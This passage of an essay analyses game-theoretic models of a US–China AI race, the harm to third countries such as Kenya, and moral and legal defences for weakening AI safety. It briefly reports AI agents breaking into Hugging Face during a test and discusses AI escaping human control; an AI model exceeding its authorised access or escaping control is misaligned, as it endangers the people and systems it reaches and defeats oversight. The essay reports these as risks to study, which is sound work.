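In that model the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds through a number called decisiveness. A state that is half a point ahead after subtracting its precautions wins about 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time if it is 10. Cutting corners helps a state most when a small advantage settles the race, so risk generally rises with decisiveness.

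Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. They may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. So whether the United States and China should reveal their AI capabilities to each other depends on how predictable progress is. If more computing power reliably produces better models, as developers have long assumed, decisiveness may be rather high.

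The paper gives four historical examples of this. In the 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. *Sputnik*, in contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and the United States made its own delayed satellite programme a priority. Argentina and Brazil had the skills to build nuclear weapons, but it was public knowledge that they were far behind, and they did not join the race. South Africa built six bombs in secret without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but four chosen examples cannot test it, and the danger in the missile case came more from owning the weapons than from careless engineering.

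Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. This is closer to what happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race. If the loser's work can also cause a disaster, each state's caution controls only part of the danger, so each gets less safety for the speed it gives up. At full enmity, with neither side knowing its capability, both choose half as much safety when winner and loser contribute equally to the danger as when only the winner does.

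### When the country behind cuts corners

If China is behind, it could gamble or wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard has little to gain from a gamble and does not use the technology unless it catches up. In that case, a wide gap is safer than a narrow one. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it will cut corners on safety because it has no other good chance of winning. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up.

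American export controls on chips could lower the risk to third countries if they keep China far behind in AI, but could raise it if they keep China only just behind and frightened. The model cannot be used to determine how large the gap must be for the controls to lower the risk.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a safety advance can increase danger through risk compensation, the tendency to act more boldly once an action has become safer. In a simplified example with the same payoffs as before, the rival's AI would be perfectly safe, and a state can deploy either a cautious system or a bold one. The cautious system gives the state a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 1% chance of disastrous failure. The bold system gives it a 60% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 12% chance of disastrous failure.

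| | Cautious system | Bold system, 12% failures | Bold system, 6% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff at *e* = 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.728 | 0.764 |
| Payoff at *e* = 1 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.564 |
| Total chance of disaster | 0.5% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the state starts with the cautious system. If researchers halve the bold system's failure rate, the state switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.5% to 3.6%. At full enmity, the state is already using the bold system, so the same research halves the risk. Safety research is therefore most likely to increase the risk while states are still avoiding the most dangerous systems. In this example, it becomes a net benefit again once the bold system's failure rate falls below about 0.8%.

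People who play such games do seem to react to their position in the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

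The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a taste for risk would explain unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, though the evidence for this is weaker and depends on which other factors the analysis includes. Each player risked only their own payoff, so the experiment did not test how people behave when strangers would share the harm. It also studied 338 people rather than governments.

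Regulation can stop competing developers from making each other worse off, but it does not help in every race. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han and several co-authors found that when victory is near, developers who ignore safety tend to win. In such races, regulation helps mainly at intermediate levels of risk, where each developer gains by neglecting safety but the group is worse off when they all do. When the risk is low enough, they all benefit from speed, and when it is high enough, they are careful even without regulation. The model measures group welfare only by the developers' own payoffs, so counting people outside the race would presumably widen the range of risks at which regulation helps.

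### Whether a bigger disaster would deter anyone

Nuclear deterrence relies on the idea that the prospect of a large enough catastrophe restrains everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails for AGI. In a simplified version of the argument, the first state to deploy AGI gains a prize, *V*, unless the AGI causes a disaster, which happens with probability *p* and inflicts a loss of *D* on each side. A state that deploys first can expect (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −*pD*, because it gets no prize but still risks the disaster. The advantage of deploying first is therefore (1 − *p*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*, so a worse disaster would not change the decision to go first.

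*D* drops out only because the rival will deploy anyway, at the same risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead let both states choose beforehand whether to pause or to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on expert surveys. If both pause, the catastrophe does not happen, so its size matters again. They find four possible situations:

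- Both states pause, because each thinks a catastrophe would be so bad that racing makes no sense whatever the other does.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

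*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a threshold for when a joint pause could hold. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the harm of doom, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A state's fear of losing does not affect the threshold, because a state whose rival has paused cannot lose. A commenter objected that leaders might value winning enormously, since superintelligence could keep them from dying of old age. That would raise the threshold, and a leader's private interest could then differ considerably from the country's.

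The prospect of a bigger disaster deters states from racing only if they believe that stopping would prevent it, which is harder to believe when there are more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because each expects to suffer the catastrophe whether or not it takes part.

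In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to slower and safer work should lead its competitors to slow down as well, according to an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work. This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the laggard speeds past a leader that has paused. The results may differ because the firms can slow down a little, whereas Roussel's states either race or stop completely, and a complete stop gives the laggard much more to gain. A leading state that wants its rival to follow may do better with a moderate slowdown than with a complete stop.

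### Whether racing is always the best reply

Advocates of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with this model and revises it in three steps. Each row of the table shows one state's payoffs; its rival's are symmetric.

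| Version | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the third version, racing is never worse than restraint and sometimes better, which game theorists call weakly dominant. Either choice yields a payoff of 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. A cautious government would therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in this version, but that is true only of strict dominance.

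The incentives change in the last version, where restraint pays 5 if the rival also holds back and racing alone pays 3. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each side wants to keep a joint pause but doesn't want to pause alone. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above one-third. The exact threshold means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to be taken seriously.

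They raise 3 to 5 on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce other dangers from AI. But two states can hold back without cooperating, and then the payoff might still be 3, so the argument partly assumes the agreement it is meant to make attractive. A better argument for the same result is that a state racing alone can also lose control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower only the payoff for a race between two states when they add the risk of catastrophe. If the risk also lowers the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2, the third version is already a stag hunt. Which game the two states are playing therefore depends on how likely a lone racer is to cause a catastrophe, and that can't be determined from a payoff table.

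### A payoff for third countries

These models leave out nearly everyone the race endangers. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the simplest illustration of why this matters if we add a third country that gets 1 if anyone's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. In a completely safe race between two bitter enemies, each racer would expect 0.5 and the third country 1. When the racers don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they cut safety to 0.5. Each racer's expected payoff then falls to 0.25 and the third country's to 0.5, so the third country loses twice as much as either racer. At full enmity, a racer does not mind whether its rival's AI succeeds or causes a disaster, so it worries only about causing a disaster itself, but the third country suffers from a disaster caused by either racer.

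The same can be done for the stag hunt, with invented payoffs for third countries that reflect only the plausible assumption that two racers are more dangerous than one:

| | Leading state | Rival | Third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Only the leading state races | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the leading state gives third countries' payoff some weight relative to its own. In the weakly dominant version, where the leading state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, any positive weight breaks the tie in favour of restraint. In the second version, where the leading state gets 4 by racing alone, the weight has to exceed one-half. If the rival is already racing, it has to exceed 1. That last condition is less demanding than it looks, because third countries have about eighteen times as many people as the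 United States. If the payoffs measure how well each person does, an American government would meet the condition by giving each of those people slightly more than one-eighteenth of the weight it gives an American.

Having one fewer competitor doesn't always reduce the danger, though the argument so far assumes it does. Suppose the leading state's AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its less careful rival's has a 15% chance. If only the winner deploys its AI and the leading state has an 80% chance of winning, the total risk is 7%. If the leading state drops out, the risk rises to 15%, so people in Kenya would be safer if it kept competing. But if both countries deploy their AI and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 19%, and the leading state lowers it to 15% by dropping out.

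Advocates of racing rely on the winner-only version, which fits a scenario where the first superintelligence prevents all others. The other version better fits accidents and misuse of today's systems, because one competitor's victory doesn't stop the rest from releasing models. Third countries with few defences would also lose more than the racers from the same accident, although Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a disaster hits all states equally.

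### War and the time for safety research

Racing also adds dangers that none of these games includes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists war as one of the three main ones, alongside losing the race and losing control of AI. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side could believe it would win a conflict. If one side feared that its rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, it might attack before that happened. The race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan is not competing for the lead, but it would be among the first to suffer.

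There are reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over AI. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues also think the danger of war would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research and regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Advocates of racing answer that safety researchers need capable models to study, and that such models can do some of the research themselves. This is a fair point about technical work, but capable models do much less to speed up parliaments or treaty negotiations. Tests that show a model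 is dangerous also do little good if competitive pressure keeps the company from stopping.

### How large the lead is

Most of these results depend on how far one country is ahead of the other, which varies by measure. The best American proprietary models are only 4.4 months ahead of the best downloadable ones, but the United States has far more computing power than China. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

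Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule for a race in which everyone's capability is public, a leader at full enmity can spend its whole lead on precautions and still win. At an enmity of 0.5 it can spend twice that, because its rival is not willing to cut safety far enough to catch up. If complete safety took a year, a leader with a 4.4-month lead could get 37% of the way there at full enmity and 73% at half. American officials who say that they cannot spare two weeks for a test are therefore claiming either that the lead has almost gone or that it is too valuable to use for testing. Over the longer term, the gap in computing power suggests that the lead may grow. But Chinese firms might steal a model or train their own on its answers, which would shrink the lead no matter how many chips American companies had.

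A lead of a few months may not bring domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that an AI might give its owner power over countries fifteen generations behind but not over a country one generation behind. If so, losing the race is less terrible than its advocates fear, and both sides have less reason for the enmity that drives them to cut corners. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could still turn a small lead into a large one, but it would also make it harder for the leader to stay in control.

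The models treat each state as a single player, but several US companies also compete with one another, and the gaps between them are probably smaller than the gap with China. Some of the pressure to cut corners therefore comes from inside the country. The US government could reduce that domestic pressure by setting common rules for its own companies, whatever China did.

### Whether China is racing

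In the stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so it matters whether China is trying to reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, who found that neither Chinese public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported the claim that it is. They add that governments were putting fairly little money into the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were free to download, none of which they would expect in an all-out race. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

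The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, holds the opposite view. As Roussel and colleagues report, it pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is evidence about one company, which the Chinese government may or may not support. China's small data centres do not settle the matter either. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and a country that cannot get enough chips may want to race as much as any other.

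The evidence of a wish to race is clearer on the American side. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 plan for AI had "Winning the Race" in its title. Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that neither country was yet in a real race to AGI.

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation on safety harder and may start the race it describes. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. If American officials think there is a 50% chance that China will hold back, restraint is worth 2.5 to them and racing is worth 2. If speeches about an all-out Chinese effort lower their estimate to 25%, restraint is worth 1.25 and racing is worth 1.5, so they race, although nothing in China has changed. Seeing this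 gives Chinese officials a good reason to race too.

Fear of falling behind a rival has driven weapons programmes before. The United States hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get there first, and in the 1950s fear of a Soviet lead that did not exist drove its missile programme. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

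## Whether a rival's racing excuses weaker safety

A government can accept that it owes other countries careful AI development and still argue that its rival's racing forces it to take less care. The argument has some merit, because a careful country that loses the race may end up protecting nobody. But the United States and China can each make this argument about the other. If it excused both of them, people in a third country such as Kenya would face risks from both and have no claim against either.

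### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2024, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. It has three main steps:

1. China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. In ten years it added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, so it can power huge data centres, and it can steal the algorithms it lacks.
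2. American restraint would therefore only hand China the lead, and even a short lead could be decisive. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with far more advanced weapons destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. Aschenbrenner thinks one to three years' lead in superintelligence could matter as much, and could even let its owner disable a rival's nuclear weapons.
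3. A Chinese victory would be worse for everyone, including third countries. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings. One with an obedient robot army and police would not, so the dictatorship could last indefinitely.

Aschenbrenner wants democracies to win because they tolerate disagreement and can correct their mistakes, not because he assumes Americans know the right values. He also argues that a large lead would help safety, since a country two years ahead could pause for six months at a dangerous point, while a country two months ahead would have no time to pause. He thinks a treaty would collapse while the race is close, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. Once the United States was sure to win, he argues, it could offer its adversaries non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules.

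The American government holds a simpler version. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls victory for the United States and its allies "imperative", because whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military power. The plan also includes better evaluations and research on controlling AI. When reporters asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he also thinks winning would help to deal with the risks. In July he had accepted the need for some guard rails, "but you want to do as little as possible", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026).

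Some people who now want to win the race used to fear it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2017 that competition between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites this warning to criticize him.

### How Chinese officials reason

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China should achieve superiority in AI. He also called for new laws and risk monitoring, according to CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The state newspaper China Daily summed up the aim as "first-mover advantage" in its report on the session, *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025).

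When American company heads called for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily's editors described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Global Times, another state newspaper, said that shutting China out would make a loss of control more likely. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports both reactions and explains that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. If they are right, a general slowdown would add little safety and would preserve the United States' lead. A Chinese commentary that Sinocism translated accuses "certain countries" of using AI governance to keep their competitive advantage.

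Some people outside China share this suspicion. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

Chinese official media have also printed the opposite view. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi said that states, especially developed countries with advanced technology, have a duty to prevent the blind development of superintelligence from creating risks beyond their borders. He would rather slow down a little than hurry. Kenya could quote him to both Beijing and Washington, though he was not announcing government policy.

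If China's racing excuses weaker safety in the United States, then American racing excuses it in China. An American could reply that the cases differ because China is a dictatorship. That is a real difference, but the excuse then depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be for everyone else, and competition alone excuses neither side.

### Whether the premises hold

Aschenbrenner's account of how China would catch up weakens the claim that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. He expects American laboratories to make most of the breakthroughs and China to steal them, because the companies guard their work badly. If he is right, faster American research would speed up China too. A government worried about its lead should therefore protect its companies' models from theft before it skips any of their safety tests.

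Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint makes a rival less likely to race, but they take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. A government that cites competition to excuse weaker safety claims to be in that situation. Analysts of China disagree about whether the claim is true. In MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says Beijing "very much" sees a race. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks Beijing cares more about spreading cheap, open AI through its economy, which could bring it great influence even if the United States stayed ahead at the frontier.

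A leading state can slow down without losing its lead if the delay is shorter than the lead. Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead, but according to Kumari, he thinks American companies can slow down as far as their lead over China allows, and that slowing down further would endanger national security.

Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that there is time for safety, so his argument gives little support for dropping safeguards permanently. It might support weaker safeguards now, while models are less dangerous, to gain time for safety when they are more dangerous. That is probably the best argument for weaker safety, but it requires a government to know roughly when it will start using its lead for safety. If it treats every gain in the lead as a reason to protect the lead, it will never take that time. The United States is only a few months ahead, which is already closer to the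 two-month lead Aschenbrenner fears than to the two-year lead he considers comfortable.

The claim about the harm of a Chinese victory is the hardest to assess. A country racing out of self-interest only needs to believe that losing would be bad for itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that to justify racing morally, it must believe that its own victory would be much better for the world, for example because a democracy is less likely to abuse such power. That is plausible, but a small group inside a democracy could seize or misuse a decisive advantage. Victory also wouldn't end the danger, because a later and more capable system could escape control even if the first one did not.

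American officials can't simply assume that Chinese companies take no precautions, even if they worry that China would win by being reckless. China has safety rules, and CNA describes a system of obligations on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke observes that China's AI industry finds it increasingly hard to treat safety as a minor concern. None of this proves that Chinese companies are careful.

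### When racing lowers expected harm

Suppose nevertheless that racing does make a Chinese victory less likely. Judged by expected harm, it is justified only if

(fall in the chance of a rival victory) × (harm of that victory) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (harm of catastrophe)

If racing cuts the chance of a rival victory from 30% to 10% and raises the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 5%, it lowers expected harm only if a rival victory would be more than a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. This is because the chance of a rival victory falls by ten times as many percentage points as the chance of catastrophe rises.

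A tenth is a high bar if the catastrophe is human extinction, because it is equivalent to 800 million deaths even if future generations don't count. For the rival's victory to be that bad, the average person would have to prefer a one-in-ten chance of dying to life after it. That is possible, since soldiers and dissidents have accepted worse odds to escape a dictatorship, but they chose the risk for themselves. The bar is lower for smaller catastrophes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set their threshold for a catastrophe at 100 million deaths, and a tenth of that is 10 million.

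The result depends heavily on the four probabilities, all of which are guesses:

| Chance of rival victory | Chance of catastrophe | How bad a rival victory must be, if catastrophe is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 10% | From 3% to 5% | More than 10 |
| From 30% to 25% | From 3% to 5% | More than 40 |
| From 30% to 10% | From 10% to 20% | More than 50 |
| From 30% to 10% | From 3% to 25% | More than 110 |

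The second row applies when a rival speeds up in response, so racing barely improves the leader's chances. In the third row, racing raises the risk from 10% to 20%, the bottom and top of Hinton's range. In the last row, racing is wrong unless losing to China would be worse than the catastrophe.

The chance of catastrophe has to include disasters that either side causes, so competing can be the safer choice if China is much less careful than the United States. But a government that wants to waive a safety test must compare competing without the test to competing with it. A two-week test would seldom change who wins, so skipping it would bring almost no expected benefit but may add a good deal to the risk of catastrophe.

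### Why third countries may count differently

The American government would see an American victory in the AI race as a success, but for Kenya it may mean that a foreign power whose elections Kenyans can't vote in controls the systems their economy depends on. Kenya therefore has to compare a Chinese victory with an American one, and the difference may be small.

Suppose that one of the two countries wins unless there is a catastrophe. With the probabilities of the main example, racing raises the chance of an American victory from 67% to 85%. The harm scores in this table are invented, on a scale where catastrophe is 100:

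| | Harm of Chinese victory | Harm of American victory | Expected harm without racing | Expected harm with racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Kenya | 30 | 25 | 28.75 | 29.25 |
| Taiwan | 60 | 5 | 24.35 | 15.25 |

Kenya fears a Chinese victory as much as the United States does, but it is still slightly worse off if the United States races. For Kenya, racing mostly changes which foreign power dominates it, and it adds risk. Taiwan has good reason to want the United States to race, although the table leaves out the danger that the race itself leads to war on the island. A government that claims to race on behalf of third countries should therefore name them and ask whether they want it to race.

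The United States could also improve its case by making its victory less threatening. If Kenya's score for an American victory fell from 25 to 20, racing would come out slightly ahead. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference and shared benefits might achieve that, but he wants the United States to make the offer only once it is sure to win, and mainly to its adversaries. By then, third countries would have borne the risk and would have little left to bargain with. The Cairo Review warns that other governments, including American allies, are already losing sight of how close the leading developers are to AGI.

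### "Someone else would do it"

Some people deny that expected harm settles the question. In a 1973 essay against utilitarianism, Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who needs work and hears of a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and get results faster. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences must tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

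A safety-minded country could reason that it should build dangerous AI because a worse country otherwise will. Bernard Williams challenged this kind of reasoning with the case of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job researching them, which a keener man will take if he refuses. Even if Williams was wrong and George should take the job, he does some good only because he would work more slowly and reluctantly than the other man. Likewise, the country's reasoning works only as long as it stays more careful than the country that would otherwise build the AI. A government that drops its safeguards to keep up with China can no longer justify itself this way.

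The argument also assumes that the rival's danger would replace the country's own. That is roughly true only if the first country to finish stops everyone else. As long as both countries keep testing and releasing models, the American risk adds to the Chinese one.

### Fair shares when the rival does not comply

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people who do their part need not make up for those who don't. If each person's fair share of famine relief is $100, each still owes only $100 when the neighbours give nothing. By analogy, the United States would not have to make up for safeguards that China leaves out, but it would still have to provide its own.

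A defender of racing can make a stronger argument from Murphy's principle. If both countries held back their models for two weeks of tests, neither would lose ground, but if only the United States did so, it would also lose two weeks of its lead. China's non-compliance therefore increases the American sacrifice, and Murphy holds that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone complied.

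Murphy, however, proposed the principle for duties to help, where people have a common burden to divide. The duty not to endanger others is different, because Kenya has a separate claim on each country that endangers it. A factory that filters its waste may unfairly lose customers to a competitor that poisons the river, but the people downstream did not cause the unfairness, and the factory may not respond by poisoning them too. Similarly, China's non-compliance could reasonably limit what the United States owes to a shared fund for poorer countries' defences, but it does not lower the standard of care for American laboratories.

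### Lesser evil

Many philosophers who believe in rights accept that one may infringe them to prevent something much worse. In the standard example, someone may divert a runaway tram that would kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. That person has threatened nobody, so this defence, unlike most of the others, clearly applies to harm done to third countries.

Preventing more harm than one imposes is not enough to justify imposing it, though. Philosophers don't agree on how much greater the prevented harm must be. If it had to be five times the harm imposed, a rival victory in the main example would have to be at least half as bad as a catastrophe, instead of a tenth as bad. The person at the switch must also have no gentler option, such as a brake. The tram example is most persuasive when that person is saving strangers. Diverting the tram from oneself onto a stranger is much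 harder to defend, and a racing government is partly saving itself.

A person who justifiably harms someone may still have to pay. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm. Minnesota's highest court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. Even a government with a sound lesser-evil argument would therefore owe something to the third countries it harmed.

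### Self-defence and supreme emergency

According to Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009), people become liable to defensive harm when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. At most, this would let the United States act against China, and even that is doubtful while China is only building AI. Kenya has threatened no one, so it is not liable to defensive harm.

Defenders are sometimes justified in endangering bystanders as a side effect. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer adds that they must try to reduce this danger, even at some sacrifice to themselves. One of his examples comes from the race for the atomic bomb. The Allies wanted to destroy a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, that produced heavy water for German nuclear research. They sent commandos instead of bombers, partly to spare Norwegian civilians. The first attempt failed and more than thirty men died,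 but a later team succeeded. By this standard, the United States would have to give up some of its lead to protect third countries, even if it were defending itself.

Walzer makes an exception for a "supreme emergency", when a danger is both imminent and so horrifying that a political community may override innocent people's rights in order to survive. He thinks this may have excused the bombing of German cities while Britain stood almost alone against the Nazis, but not after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and a Nazi victory was no longer close. Most of the bombing came later, which suggests that governments are slow to notice when an emergency has ended.

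The phrase comes from Winston Churchill, who used it in December 1939 when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to stop iron ore from reaching Germany. He wrote that small nations "must not tie our hands" while Britain was fighting for their freedom. Asking Kenya to tolerate more danger because an American victory would protect it relies on nearly the same argument. Walzer was not persuaded by Churchill's argument, although he had no doubt that Britain's cause was just. He also rejects Germany's excuse for invading neutral Belgium in 1914. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had told parliament that necessity knows no law and that Germany would make good the wrong once it had reached its military goal. The route through Belgium promised a faster victory over France, but it was far from Germany's only means of survival.

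In principle, a supreme emergency could excuse risks to third countries. A rival about to gain permanent control of the world might qualify, but the prospect of a rival with a better model next year does not. Third countries could also claim a supreme emergency, because a 2% risk of extinction caused by the race would threaten Kenya's survival as much as America's.

### Countermeasures and necessity in law

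A state that has failed in its due diligence towards other countries may still escape responsibility if it has a legal excuse. The International Law Commission listed such excuses in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Self-defence is of little use to a racing state, because the UN Charter ties it to an armed attack.

Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer comply with its duties. Competing in AI is lawful, so the United States would first have to show that China had breached an obligation towards it, perhaps by failing to control a dangerous company. Even then it could act only against China. In the leading precedent, a German submarine sank the *Cysne*, a Portuguese ship carrying timber for British mines, in 1915, while Portugal was neutral. Germany argued that it had widened its list of forbidden cargoes in response to British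 violations. Arbitrators decided in 1930 that such reprisals are permissible only against the state that provoked them. A Kenyan firm may have to accept losing business because of American measures against China, but the United States owes its duty of care to Kenya, so a breach by China does not suspend it. Skipping a safety test also fails as a countermeasure because it puts no pressure on China to obey the law.

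Necessity is the excuse that best fits the plea of competition, because it does not depend on any wrongdoing by the state that suffers. Article 25 sets these conditions:

- the act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community as a whole;
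- the duty itself must not rule out the excuse;
- the state must not have contributed to the emergency.

The commission's example of a genuine case is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off the English coast in 1967. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

National survival is surely an essential interest, but leadership of a profitable industry probably isn't. The peril is harder to establish. Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube in 1989 and pleaded necessity, citing environmental dangers. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be "imminent" if it is certain to come, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. A Chinese superintelligence that dominates the world is at least as uncertain. If a court accepted such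 speculative dangers, third countries could use the same reasoning to demand precautions against a loss of control.

The "only way" requirement is also strict. The commission rules out necessity if the state has another lawful option, even a costlier or less convenient one, and it counts cooperation with other states among the options. The United States could guard its models better or seek an agreement with China. MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 on a channel for discussing AI incidents. This falls far short of a joint slowdown, but it makes it harder to claim that China won't talk.

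Racing could also impair other states' essential interests, including the survival of their people. The commission holds that the interest a state invokes must outweigh the others on a reasonable assessment, not only in that state's own judgment. A rise of two percentage points in the risk of human extinction would mean about 153 million expected deaths outside the United States.

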